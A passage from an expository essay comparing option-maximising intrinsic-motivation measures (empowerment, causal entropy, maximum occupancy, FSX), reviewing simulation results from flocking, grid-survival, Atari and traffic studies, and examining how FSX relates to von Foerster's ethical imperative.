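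where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. Suppose two actions lead to equally valuable states, but one has a certain result and the other has two equally likely successors. According to this formula, the agent takes the random action $2^{\beta/\alpha}$ times as often. With equal weights it takes the random action twice as often, and with $\beta = 0$ it takes both equally often. An action that scatters the agent evenly over 100 equally valuable cells would be 100 times as likely as a predictable one if the weights were equal.

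An agent with a positive $\beta$ can therefore prefer noise. In simulation, such agents were sometimes drawn to a room where their moves had random results, though agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this preference as a possible strength of the theory, because people also prefer noisy stimuli under some conditions, but it is a fault in a courier that must eventually deliver something.

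Setting $\beta$ to zero removes this preference but exposes a different weakness. In a jammed cell, all five actions leave the agent where it is. If those actions are still available, the agent can choose among them at random, and its action entropy is as high as in the ordinary cell. The table gives scores for the first step alone, with $\alpha = 1$ and each of the five actions equally likely. All scores except the option count are in bits.

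| Cell | Option count | Empowerment | Causal entropy | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: five known results | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Faulty: random landing on 100 cells | 100 | 0 | 6.64 | 2.32 | 8.97 |
| Jammed: no action has any effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Only empowerment ranks the ordinary cell above both of the others. With $\beta = 0$, occupancy is the same for all three cells on the first step, but may differ later if the cells lead to places with different numbers of actions.

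In their simulations, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid the jammed-cell problem by limiting the list of available actions. An agent has nine moves in the open and fewer beside a wall, while a dead agent has only one action, "stay", for ever. Death therefore has no future entropy, and the agent avoids it. Empowerment does not require the designer to shorten the list. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death by giving every action the same effect, which reduces empowerment to zero. A designer who uses occupancy has to decide in advance which actions are real, and a mistake can lead the agent to stay in a place where it can do nothing.

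How the designer measures action entropy affects whether options have any value. Many reinforcement-learning methods, which train agents with rewards, measure entropy relative to a default policy. If the default policy chooses evenly among the available actions, the measure becomes $H(A\mid s) - \ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|$, where $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is the number of those actions. An agent that chooses evenly then scores zero whether it has three actions or five, so it gains nothing from having more. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use absolute entropy for this reason.

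They also note that a negative $\beta$ would approximate empowerment, since the agent would seek varied actions with predictable results, but they do not pursue this case. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, the faulty cell scores −4.32 bits and the ordinary cell 2.32, which is the right order. But the jammed cell also scores 2.32, so the approximation works only where different actions lead to different states.

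Two papers by occupancy researchers, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation* and *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, report that agents maximising empowerment settle into a few predictable patterns, often near unstable points such as a pole balanced upright. This counts against empowerment as a theory of lively animal behaviour, but it is only a minor objection to using empowerment to keep options open, because an agent can do that by holding a position from which it could go almost anywhere.

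### One name for several principles

These differences bear on the 2020 dispute over "future state maximisation" as an umbrella term. An article had grouped empowerment with other principles under the term. *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative*, a critical commentary from the University of Hertfordshire, examines how empowerment relates to those principles and finds that existing research on empowerment supports some of the article's claims and contradicts others.

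*Authors' Response FSX Models and Their Building Blocks* (Hornischer, Plakolb and colleagues, 2020) replies to the commentaries in the same issue of the journal as the original article. According to the response, the commentaries had suggested applying FSX to many different systems, so certain definitions needed clarifying. The response discusses several core terms and returns to the compatibility of FSX with von Foerster's imperative.

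Clearer definitions help, but the measures would still disagree about the faulty cell. An agent that maximises the option count or causal entropy prefers the cell, one that maximises empowerment avoids it, and the choice of one that follows the occupancy principle depends on $\beta$. In a deterministic world, the umbrella term does little harm if it covers only the option count and empowerment, because these always lead to the same choice there. When actions have random results, a designer cannot predict even the first move of an "FSX agent" without knowing which measure it uses.

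Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, maximum occupancy and a theory called *active inference* are all forms of entropy maximisation under some constraint. Empowerment fits this description well. It is the largest possible value of $H(O) - H(O\mid A)$, where $O$ is what the agent later observes and $A$ is its actions. The first term rewards variety in what the agent observes, and the second penalises any variety the agent does not control. At the faulty cell, the two terms are equal, so empowerment is zero.

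In active inference, an agent acts so that its observations fit its model of the world, which can include expectations about its own condition, such as a normal body temperature. This fit is the constraint. Kiefer builds on an earlier result that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which all policies are equally risky. A policy's risk, in this theory, is the gap between the outcomes it would bring and the outcomes the agent prefers.

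Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy also has a constraint, although its formula contains only entropy to maximise. The constraint is hidden in the way Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death. In their simulations, a dead agent stays in one state for ever, with zero entropy. Kiefer objects that physical death breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and the agent's matter becomes more disordered. An agent that only maximised entropy should therefore favour death. The simulated agent avoids death because the designer has divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states, and the agent has to keep that division intact to go on acting.

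The objection is strongest when $\beta$ is positive, because disorder in the world then adds to the agent's score. Kiefer notes that the experiments mostly set $\beta$ to zero. With $\beta$ at zero, a dead agent with one action scores nothing, however disordered its remains are, and the constraint comes from the designer's list of available actions.

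## What simulated agents and robots did under the rule

In simulation, agents that maximise their future options have balanced poles, formed flocks, evaded a predator and learned to walk on four legs, all without a reward. Most had an accurate model of their surroundings, and in several cases the designer also decided which states, such as a collision or a fall, would end the agent's future. *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy* (Hernandez Cerezo, Duran Ballester and Baxevanakis, 2018) reports a program that beat the best earlier results on 49 of 55 video games. But the program also pursued each game's points, so its success is much weaker evidence for keeping options open.

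The main experiments differ in what the agent pursued and in how much the designer supplied:

| Experiment | What the agent pursued | Designer's reward | Model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle, pole and two puzzles (2013) | Causal entropy | None | The simulation's own physics |
| Flock (2019) | Number of distinct views | None, but a collision ends a branch | Exact positions, guessed movements of others |
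| Grid, pole and four-legged robot (2024) | Entropy of future actions | None, but death leaves only one action | Exact for the grid and pole; the robot learned by trial |
| Atari games (2018) | Game score and variety of futures | Game score | Exact copy of the game |
| Traffic (2023) | Survival, closeness to a goal and variety of futures | Closeness to the goal | Exact road, guessed movements of others |

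### A pole on a cart and an object on a string

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their causal entropic force to four simple mechanical systems. The force acts only on certain parts of each system, such as the cart under a pole. It pushes those parts in the directions that open up the most varied long-term paths, based on imagined futures in which small random jolts move the same parts. The paths include the motion of every part of the system, even parts the force cannot push directly, so an agent can gain paths by setting another object free.

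The simplest system was a particle in a box, which moved to the centre. In another experiment, a pole started out hanging straight down from a cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the cart can easily swing an upright pole to any other angle. A pole whirling in circles also passes through every angle, but it keeps turning the same way, so it can reach fewer angular momenta.

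The other two systems imitate tests that biologists give to animals. In the tool puzzle, a large disc represents the animal, a small disc represents the tool, and another small disc sits inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, where it knocked the trapped disc free. The large disc could then push the freed disc about.

In the string-pulling puzzle, two discs sit in separate compartments, each with a handle at one end of the same string. The string runs around a bar that carries a third disc, which neither can reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling together moved the bar much more strongly than pulling separately. They also started the two discs at uneven positions, so that if one pulled at the wrong moment, the string would slip away from the other. The discs first lined up with each other, then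 pushed both handles down together and brought the third disc within reach.

Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics, quotes Wissner-Gross as saying that the software "self-determines what its own objective is". This is true in the sense that neither disc had a reward for retrieving the object. But in both puzzles the solution also opens the most paths, because a freed disc can move in more ways than a trapped one. If retrieving the object had jammed the compartment, the same force would have pushed the discs away from the solution.

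The designers also had to set the strength of the force and the horizon. Interesting behaviour arose when the force was strong relative to the system's own energies, such as the energy needed to lift the pole, and when the horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale, which for the pole is the time it takes to swing through a half-circle. The article illustrates each puzzle with a sequence of snapshots and gives no success rates, so it does not establish how reliably the discs solve them.

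These systems also avoid the problem of the faulty cell, where causal entropy favours random results that the agent cannot control. Here the random jolts act only on the parts that the force can push, so they stand in for actions the agent might take, and a varied future is roughly one the agent could steer towards. A harder test would add noise elsewhere, such as an object that jumps about on its own. Kappen's objection is also still open. He calculated that the force should be zero for the particle and the pole, so it is unclear what moved them in the simulation.

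### Fifty agents that form a flock

The flock tests FSX more directly, because its agents count distinct states. Charlesworth and Turner placed 50 disks on an endless plane. At each step, a disk moves forward by 8, 10 or 12 times its radius, or turns 15 degrees left or right at the middle speed. Its state is the pattern of other disks its 40 sensors detect. It gets no reward for staying close to the others or heading the same way.

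The disks formed a tight group that moved in nearly the same direction. Charlesworth and Turner measure this with an order parameter, the length of the average of the agents' direction vectors. It is 1 if every agent heads the same way and close to 0 if a large group heads in random directions. The flock scored about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for flocks of starlings. In flocks of 50 to 200 agents, the distance over which agents' movements matched grew in proportion to the size of the flock, as it does in starlings.

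Agents seeking variety formed an orderly flock because the rule counts the views an agent could have later, not how varied the flock is now. Inside a compact flock, a small change in speed or heading changes where many neighbours appear in an agent's view, while a distant agent sees much the same thing whatever it does. The flock also settled at a density where roughly half of each agent's sensors had another agent in view. A half-filled view allows the most variety, since there are about 138 billion ways to switch on 20 of 40 sensors but only 780 ways to switch on 2.

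The main doubt about this result is that the agents' forecasts might be causing the alignment. In the simplest version, every agent assumes that the others will keep flying straight at the middle speed, which is a good forecast in a flock that is already aligned but a poor one elsewhere.

Charlesworth and Turner tested this with two other forecasts. In the first, an agent expects the others to steer towards a given level of order. They ran the simulation, measured the resulting order, put that value into the forecast and ran it again. The assumed and actual order converged whether the initial assumption was too high or too low. The second forecast, based on the Vicsek model, a standard simulation in which each agent copies its neighbours' average heading with some noise, also converged.

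This shows that the agents' expectations can match their behaviour, but not that agents would align whatever they expected. Both alternative forecasts include some tendency to align, and with the order-seeking forecast the flock broke into smaller groups when the assumed order was below about 0.9.

Charlesworth and Turner also trained a neural network on the simulated flights, and it learned to approximate the rule. An animal or a small robot might therefore behave as if it were counting futures without working through a decision tree, although this network learned from agents that did the full count.

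The empowerment-maximising agents of Shah and colleagues split into two opposing bands. Unlike Charlesworth and Turner's agents, which count states, they choose from a continuous range of actions in a continuous world, and their movements physically affect one another. A clean comparison of counting states with maximising empowerment would therefore require running both measures on the same agents.

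### Surviving without a reward for survival

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used tasks in which the agent can die. In the simplest task, an agent moves around four connected rooms, each with a small food source in one corner. It loses one unit of energy per step and dies when it has none left. It can store up to 100 units, and in the main example each visit to food adds 10. With $\beta$ at zero, the agent maximises only the entropy of its future actions.

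The occupancy agent was compared with a random walker and with an agent rewarded for eating, which normally took the best action but sometimes picked one at random. Over episodes of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent spread its time across all four rooms and visited every location unless each meal supplied very little energy. The reward-driven agent spent most of its time beside one food source. The random walker starved before it had explored much of the building.

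When its energy was low, the occupancy agent headed straight for food with almost no variation. It adapted its behaviour in the same way when it played a mouse in a grid with a cat, one food source and a home the cat could not enter. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then reached the unguarded food. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving.

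In this task, the comparison agent received a reward of 1 for every step it survived. It also learned to circle the obstacle, but about 90% of its circuits were clockwise, while the occupancy agent went each way about equally often. A mouse with two escape routes would probably cope better if something blocked one, but the experiment did not test this.

Two agents survived the pole task but behaved very differently. In this task, an agent dies if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The agent rewarded for staying alive held the pole nearly upright, the position furthest from failure. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side and moved along much of the track, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing.

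These comparisons measure how varied the agents' behaviour is, not how well they survive. For the grid tasks, the walking robot and an additional test with the pole, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the reward-driven agent just enough random moves to match the occupancy agent's average lifetime, so the lifetimes cannot show which objective is safer. An agent that maximises the entropy of its actions would naturally behave more variably than one that does not. It is more interesting that the occupancy agent stayed alive and found food, although neither was part of its objective.

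In another version of the pole task, pushes on the right half of the track sometimes failed. An agent that valued only varied actions avoided that side. When the agent also valued random results (weight $\beta$ above zero), it spent more time there, which could substantially reduce its life expectancy. With $\beta = 1$, the agent was most attracted to that side when pushes failed at an intermediate rate. A designer who wants a robot to keep working therefore has good reason to leave $\beta$ at zero.

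Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran agents that maximised empowerment. In the four-room grid, with a five-step horizon, the agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. When balancing a pole, with a three-step horizon, the agent kept the pole near upright, much as the reward-driven agent did.

The experiment closest to a robot used a simulated four-legged machine, which fails if its body touches the ground or rises too high. The agent had no exact model of its body and learned through *soft actor-critic*, a standard training method that normally combines a reward with the entropy of actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set the reward to zero, leaving only the entropy.

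The occupancy agent learned to stay up and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. An agent rewarded only for staying alive travelled much less and stayed in one place for long periods. When the task included energy and a distant food source, the occupancy agent went directly to the food and then roamed away from it. These results are the best evidence from these tasks that the approach can work with a complicated body and without an exact model. However, the agent practised in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage.

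### What produced the Atari scores

Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues' program uses a method called *Fractal Monte Carlo*. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018), in *Fractal AI*, describe the theory behind it, which takes its inspiration from causal entropic forces. The method sends out walkers, but the program repeatedly moves walkers from poor positions to better ones:

1. The program makes many copies of the current game, one per walker. It gives each walker a random first move and records that move as the walker's label.
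2. It calculates a *virtual reward* for every walker, the product of the game score at the walker's position and the walker's distance from another walker chosen at random. It first rescales both numbers so that neither dominates.
3. It compares each walker with another random walker. A walker with a lower virtual reward may jump to the other's position and take over its label. This is called *cloning*. Walkers whose game has ended also move to the position of a survivor.
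4. Walkers that have not jumped make another random move, and the program repeats the scoring and cloning until it reaches its horizon or its limit on computation.
5. It counts the labels and favours the first move that the most walkers now carry.

The distance in step 2 makes the method favour options. It gives a walker credit for being somewhere the others are not, which keeps the walkers spread over many futures. But the method multiplies that distance by the game score, so it also draws walkers towards points. The text of *Fractal AI* makes this clear, although its printed pseudocode has the comparison in step 3 the wrong way round. As printed, the code would move only walkers with a virtual reward of zero.

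On 51 of 55 Atari games, the program beat an average human player who had practised for two hours. On 25 games, it either reached the maximum score the game could award or beat the human record. In 11 of those 25, it reached the limit of the game's score counter, usually 999,999.

It could do this partly because it had a perfect forecast. An Atari emulator is software that can save a game, copy it and continue each copy separately. Each walker therefore tried its moves under the game's real rules, and the program could check whether a move led to a lost life before making it. Human players cannot do this, and neither could the learning programs in the comparison, which had to improve from past games. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester describe the comparison as "apples-to-bananas".

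Other planning programs make a fairer comparison, because they also try moves in copies of the game. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues compared their program with UCT, a widely used method that builds a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the promising branches. Their program matched or beat UCT's published scores on all eight games for which they found results. On Space Invaders, for instance, it scored 17,970 points with about 1,800 simulated moves per decision, while UCT scored 2,354 with three million. This is strong evidence that moving walkers around is an efficient way to search, at least on these games.

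It is less clear how much of the advantage came from variety. UCT also uses the game score, but the two methods differ in many other ways. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues chose the settings for each game "by experimentation and intuition". A clearer test would run the same walkers with the same settings, with and without the distance term.

*Fractal AI* claims in a later table that its program beat the best planning result on all 50 games listed. The scores in the table show the program ahead on 45 games and tied at the maximum score on four. On the remaining game, Wizard of Wor, the program scored 99,900 and the earlier planner 161,640, although the emulator apparently stops counting at 99,999.

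Some of the tests behind that table used a second version of the method, which is further from an agent making one decision at a time. The walkers start at the beginning of the game and search without a horizon until one reaches a target score. The program then shows the highest-scoring path. This version searches for a good recording of the game, and it works only because the walkers can try as many copies of the game as they need before the program shows a result.

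The designer also has to decide how to measure the distance between two states. In eight games, Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues compared distances between screen images with distances between copies of the game's internal memory. Using memory instead of images raised scores by 61% on average, or by about 32% with Video Pinball excluded. A small change in memory can cause a large flash on the screen, so two images may look very different when the games are nearly the same.

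*Fractal AI* also includes a continuous-movement task in which a simulated rocket trails a hook on a rubber band and must collect falling rocks. With 300 walkers, the rocket managed several deliveries in a row. This task too relied on a reward, for keeping the rocket undamaged and bringing the hook nearer to its target. The designers measured the distance between walkers using only the rocket's position and velocity, and performance fell when they included the rest of the state.

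The method does allow a designer to remove the score. In a more general form, the virtual reward is

$$VR = R^{\alpha} D^{\beta}$$

where $R$ is the rescaled reward, $D$ is the rescaled distance to another walker, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. This $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with the weights in the maximum occupancy principle. With $\alpha = 0$, the reward drops out and only distance matters. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester call this "common sense" mode and regard it as nearly equivalent to maximising empowerment. They describe it as an autopilot that can keep a plane out of danger almost indefinitely.

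Neither work gives Atari scores for this mode, which would have been the real test of the option principle. Such an agent might last a long time in games where losing a life removes most of its futures, but it would have no reason to collect points unless they happened to come with survival. As they stand, the Atari results support variety as an aid to reaching a known goal, as mobility is for an Othello player.

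### Cars that stop giving way

Plakolb and Strelkovskii adapted the same method to traffic and varied the weight on the reward, so their model shows how an agent's behaviour changes with the importance of its goal. Each simulated car is 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, with a top speed of 24 metres per second. In the main test, cars start close together on a road with two lanes, each three metres wide. An object blocks the right-hand lane after 23 metres, so the cars have to share the other lane.

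For each decision, a car's program sends out walkers, each with a random first action that combines steering with acceleration or braking. Before each further step, the program checks whether any walkers have hit another car or left the road, and replaces those with copies of survivors. It then compares the walkers' virtual rewards and clones walkers as in the Atari program. The reward is $1/d$, where $d$ is the walker's distance from the car's goal at the far end of the road. When the walkers reach the horizon, the car takes the average of the first actions they still carry.

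The first pass is Plakolb and Strelkovskii's main change to the method. In *Fractal AI*, one reward can represent both staying alive and reaching a goal. They point out that setting $\alpha$ to zero then removes the information about both, so the agent may steer into states it cannot survive. In their model, a walker that crashes drops out whatever $\alpha$ is.

In the second pass, a walker with virtual reward $VR_i$ takes the place of a walker with a higher virtual reward $VR_j$ with probability

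$$p = \frac{VR_j - VR_i}{VR_i}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose walker A is nearer the goal but close to other walkers, with a rescaled reward of 1.2 and a distance of 0.9. Walker B is further back and more isolated, with a reward of 0.8 and a distance of 1.2. The weight $\alpha$ determines which of them is likely to survive the comparison:

| α | Virtual reward of A | Virtual reward of B | Result |
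|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | A moves to B with probability 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.10 | A moves to B with probability 13% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.96 | B moves to A with probability 13% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.77 | B moves to A with probability 69% |

At low values, the walkers spread out, and the car's decision reflects many different futures. At high values, they concentrate on the futures that reach the goal fastest.

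Plakolb and Strelkovskii tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 2, with different horizons and numbers of walkers, and averaged 30 runs for each combination. They recorded how long the last car took to pass the 60-metre mark and the "damage", which was the total area by which cars overlapped one another or the edges of the accessible road. With one decision a second, values between about 0.3 and 0.5 gave the best results.

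With $\alpha$ close to zero, the cars had little tendency to move, and some got stuck in poor positions. With high values, they stopped cooperating, and each car pushed towards the gap instead of letting another through. They often blocked one another, so the group got past the obstacle more slowly.

Cars that made two decisions a second did better overall, and high values of $\alpha$ did less harm. This suggests that slow reactions caused some of the trouble. Plakolb and Strelkovskii raise a similar possibility about earlier simulations of cooperation. If agents move one after another, each knows exactly where the others have just gone. With short enough time steps, it can adjust to every move, and the group may look cooperative even though no agent planned for the others' moves.

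The rescaling formula may also have affected the results at high $\alpha$. Before calculating the virtual reward, the program measures how many standard deviations each value is above or below the average, then rescales it. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester print two versions of this rescaling. In one, the rescaled value always rises with the original, but in the other it drops sharply just above the average. The version Plakolb and Strelkovskii print uses $e^x$ up to $x = 1$ and $1 + \ln x$ above it, so the rescaled value drops from about 2.7 to 1 just above $x = 1$. A walker 1.1 standard deviations above average would therefore score less than one 0.9 above. If the simulation used the formula as printed, it undervalued many of the best futures, and a higher $\alpha$ would have made this worse.

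On an open road, the cars also slowed down as the road became more crowded, and when one car braked, the disturbance passed back through the cars behind it, as happens in real traffic. Plakolb and Strelkovskii compare these patterns with an established model that gives each driver explicit rules for following the car in front. They acknowledge that such patterns might appear in any traffic system, so the patterns are weak evidence that people drive by keeping their options open.

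The method also takes a lot of computation, since every car needs its own walkers for every decision. Plakolb and Strelkovskii consider it practical only for systems with few agents. All of their cars had the same settings, so the model does not show how a patient driver would fare among impatient ones.

The clearest result for the option principle is that the cars needed a goal as well as room to manoeuvre. It is less clear how much the room to manoeuvre contributed. Raising $\alpha$ gives the distance between walkers less relative weight, but that distance stays in the formula. A car that avoided collisions and headed for its goal, with no credit for variety, might have passed the obstacle just as well.

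## Von Foerster's ethical imperative

In the traffic simulation, cars with only a weak pull towards their goal let one another through the gap, although each car's program evaluated only that car's own futures. Three years earlier, in 2020, Hornischer, Plakolb, Jäger and Füllsack had tied this kind of calculation to ethics in *Foresight Rather than Hindsight?*, which presents FSX as a "computational interpretation" of a rule from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." The two rules sound alike, but FSX concerns what one agent can reach, while an ethical rule normally concerns how people should treat one another. Von Foerster supplied only part of the argument needed to get from the first to the second.

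### Von Foerster and second-order cybernetics

Von Foerster (1911–2002) was a physicist from Vienna who moved to the United States in 1949 and later founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. In the preface to his essay collection *Understanding Understanding* (von Foerster, 2003), he recalls joining a group that met every year in New York to discuss "circular causal and feedback mechanisms". Its members included the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of such mechanisms. A thermostat is a simple example of one. It turns the heating on, senses that the room has warmed and turns the heating off, so its actions and what it senses affect each other.

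*Second-order cybernetics* includes the observer in the system being observed. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) illustrates this with a theory of the brain. Writing such a theory requires a brain, so a complete theory would have to account for its own writing. He thought that people cannot observe society from outside either, because whatever they do changes both society and themselves.

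### From "Thou shalt" to "I shall"

The imperative comes from von Foerster's 1973 essay "On Constructing a Reality". He later became unhappy with its wording because "Act always" tells somebody else what to do, which makes it morality rather than ethics by his own distinction. In the Paris lecture, he traces moral codes to people who regard themselves as independent observers and so feel able to tell others "Thou shalt" or "Thou shalt not". People who regard themselves as participants can give orders only to themselves, in the form "I shall" or "I shall not", and he calls this the origin of ethics.

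Von Foerster admitted the slip to an interviewer, Bernhard Poerksen, and said he should have written "Heinz, act always as to increase the number of choices" (quoted in Dodig-Crnkovic, *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative*). The online edition of von Foerster's booklet of aphorisms, *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (1995), gives "I always act so as to increase the number of choices" as the preferred form. A note there adds a milder version, "I always try to act".

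If a robot counts as an agent, a designer who builds the imperative into it is giving an order to another agent, which von Foerster wanted to avoid. If the robot is a tool, the designer is acting on an "I shall" of her own and remains responsible for what the robot does. The second description fits von Foerster's ethics much better, but it means that the designer follows the imperative, not the robot.

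The lecture also suggests why von Foerster cared about choices. He complains that people escape responsibility by saying "I have no choice but X", when they could say that they had many choices and decided on X. Hierarchies make this easier, because everyone in one can claim to have followed instructions. On this reading, more choices are good partly because they make it harder to disown a decision. FSX has no counterpart to this reason, because an agent that counts reachable states gains nothing from being answerable for the one it ends up in.

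Von Foerster's imperative and FSX also differ over what to count. Pangaro, a software designer who knew von Foerster, writes in his tribute *Invitation to Recursioning* that von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations. He wanted a thoughtful set of viable alternatives, each a path to effective action in the context of a person's goals. The ten numbered tiles in the corner of the grid are arbitrary variations of this kind, and a plain count rewards the agent for staying near them. Pangaro is reporting a private conversation from 1998, and the mention of goals may be his own gloss. If his report is accurate, the imperative presupposes goals, which FSX is meant to do without.

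Finally, von Foerster wrote "increase" rather than "maximise". Under FSX, an agent in the middle of the 10 by 10 grid can stay there for ever, because no other cell has a higher count. Under the imperative, taken literally, it would still have to increase its number of choices. A person in that position could do so by knocking a door through the wall, but an FSX agent could choose this only if the designer had already put door-making into the model.

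### The argument from two solipsists

Hornischer, Plakolb, Jäger and Füllsack connect the two rules in four steps:

1. Models create virtual options, because an agent with a model can try out actions in it before carrying one out.
2. Two *solipsists*, people who each claim to be the centre of the world and the only reality in it, contradict each other when they meet.
3. Self and other are therefore both parts of a model, and they should not exclude each other.
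4. The imperative extends the maximising of options from the single agent to society.

Only the encounter between the solipsists comes from von Foerster. He uses it in the 1973 essay, just before he states the imperative, and bases it on what he calls the principle of relativity. The *Anthology* states this principle as a rule to reject any hypothesis that holds for A and for B separately but not for both together. The claim to be the centre of the world is such a hypothesis, so both solipsists should give it up. In the essay, von Foerster then locates reality in the relationship between the two people. The 2020 article reinterprets this relationship in terms of what a model contains. It also adds virtual options, an idea with roots in von Foerster's view that the nervous system computes a stable reality, and extends option maximisation to society.

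### Virtual options

Dodig-Crnkovic objects on biological grounds to the claim that models create options. The 2020 article begins from the broad thesis that space and time are constructions that emerge from the use of models. She replies that a bacterium gets its space and time directly from physics and has no model other than its body. She also cites Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots, which function well without any internal model of their surroundings. But she accepts that more complex organisms examine possible actions before carrying them out, and the argument for the imperative depends only on this narrower point.

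A more serious difficulty is that virtual options can be false, like the rooms behind the locked doors on the courier's map. An accurate map would have removed three virtual options and corrected the courier's count. So a model is valuable because it shows an agent which of its options are real, and this can reduce the number it counts. If "the number of choices" meant the number of virtual options, the simplest way to obey the imperative would be to believe in options that do not exist.

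### The solipsists' quarrel

Two people cannot both be the sole reality, but it does not follow that neither of them is. Suppose Ann is the tallest person in one room and Ben is the tallest in another. When they meet, "I am the tallest person here" can no longer be true of both, and under the principle of relativity both would have to withdraw the claim, even though one of them may well be taller. The principle is reasonable for the solipsists because nothing favours one of them over the other, but it is not a law of logic.

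A determined solipsist can also easily reject the argument. The other person's claim troubles her only if she takes that person to be real, but to her that person is imaginary and only talks like a solipsist.

Von Foerster acknowledges in the 1973 essay that the principle of relativity is not a logical necessity and that anyone is free to adopt or reject it. He generalises the point in the Paris lecture. Some questions, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two, already have an answer in the framework in which people ask them. Others, he says, are undecidable in principle, including "Am I apart from the universe?" and "Am I part of the universe?". On these questions we are "under no compulsion, not even under that of logic", so we are responsible for the answers we choose.

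This greatly limits what a computational version of the argument can achieve. A better model or a longer horizon would not reveal any error in an agent that treats itself as the only thing that matters. The agent will treat others as mattering only if someone has decided that it should.

Von Foerster was a constructivist, meaning he believed that people build the reality they know and do not simply discover it. *Constructivists Should Drop the Claim of Ethical Responsibility*, a commentary on an article by Andreas Quale, agrees with Quale that constructivism is ethically neutral and argues that responsibility does not follow from it either. This criticism applies to one part of von Foerster's position. Being able to choose otherwise may make a person answerable for the choice, but it does not establish to whom they are answerable, or for what. A person could, for example, decide to ignore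 everyone else and accept full responsibility for that decision.

### Having others in the model

"Self and other should not exclude each other" can mean that a consistent model can include both, or that neither party should take away the other's options. The imperative depends on the second meaning, but the encounter between the solipsists supports at most the first.

In the simulations already described, a better model of others gives an agent no reason to leave them more options. The agents in Charlesworth and Turner's flock model one another but count only their own future views, and the mouse that had to get past a cat used what it knew of the cat to reach the food. A better model makes an agent better at cooperating with others or outmanoeuvring them, whichever serves its own future.

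### Whose choices?

The imperative refers to "the number of choices" but does not specify whose. Suppose two hospital courier robots, A and B, are waiting for the same lift, and A controls the button. A can take the lift alone, send B up alone, or hold the doors so that both ride to the next floor. The table gives the number of rooms each robot could then reach within the horizon.

| A's action | A's rooms | B's rooms | Total | The worse-off courier's rooms |
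|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Send B up | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Share the lift | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

If only A's choices count, A takes the lift. If the total counts, A sends B up. If A tries to leave the worse-off courier with as many choices as possible, A shares. The imperative is compatible with all three readings, and each has a drawback. Maximising the total disregards who has the choices, so it would favour giving one courier access to the whole building over a fair split whenever that made the sum higher. Protecting the worse-off courier can mean giving up many of one courier's options to save a few of the other's.

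FSX as defined so far avoids this ambiguity because it counts only A's rooms, so A takes the lift. The rule does not require A to consider B, so a duty to others has to come from outside it. Lowe (2020), in *Maximization of Future Internal States?*, describes the approach as "rewarding" actions that lead to more possible actions, and the agent gets credit for increasing its own possibilities.

Another of von Foerster's maxims might bridge the gap: "A is better off when B is better off". Pangaro dates it to 1972 and connects it with the imperative. As a statement of fact, it is false in the lift example, where sending B up leaves A with three rooms instead of nine. It may be true over a longer period, if B later returns the favour or brings A's supplies down with it. A long enough horizon could therefore make an FSX agent considerate, but only towards those able to repay it. The maxim works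 better as a commitment by A to treat B's gain as its own. A would have to decide to value B's gain in this way, because it could not learn to do so by counting future states.

Even then, the number of rooms a person can reach is a poor measure of her choices. A patient who has never heard of a second treatment can reach it, in the sense that some series of actions open to her would lead to it, but she can't choose it until somebody tells her about it. Telling her gives her another choice without changing the set of states she can reach. Von Foerster was addressing therapists and others who work with people, and much of what they do to increase choice is to make people aware of options they already had.

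### An interpretation or an overlap

*Constructivist Foundations* published several commentaries alongside the 2020 article, including the Hertfordshire critique of FSX as an umbrella term. Rovenskaya and Strelkovskii (2020), in *Control and Behavior*, agree that FSX and the imperative look similar but call FSX a "computational overlap" with the imperative, not an interpretation of it. They also relate both ideas to robust control, an engineering theory of systems under uncertainty. Strelkovskii was not opposed to FSX and later built the traffic simulation with Plakolb, one of the article's four authors.

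FSX is better described as overlapping with the imperative than as interpreting it. If it were an interpretation, working out what FSX recommends would be a way of working out what the imperative requires. An overlap means only that the two sometimes agree. They agree when an agent is alone on an empty floor, since nobody else's choices could count. At the lift they agree only if the imperative concerns A's choices alone, and on that reading it is hard to see what makes it ethical.

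In their reply to the commentaries, Hornischer and colleagues discuss the "compatibility" of FSX with the imperative. This is a weaker relation than the one in the title of their original article, and much easier to defend. Two rules are compatible if an agent can follow both, and a courier could do so by keeping its own options open whenever this took nothing from anyone else.

### Can a program carry an implicit ethics?

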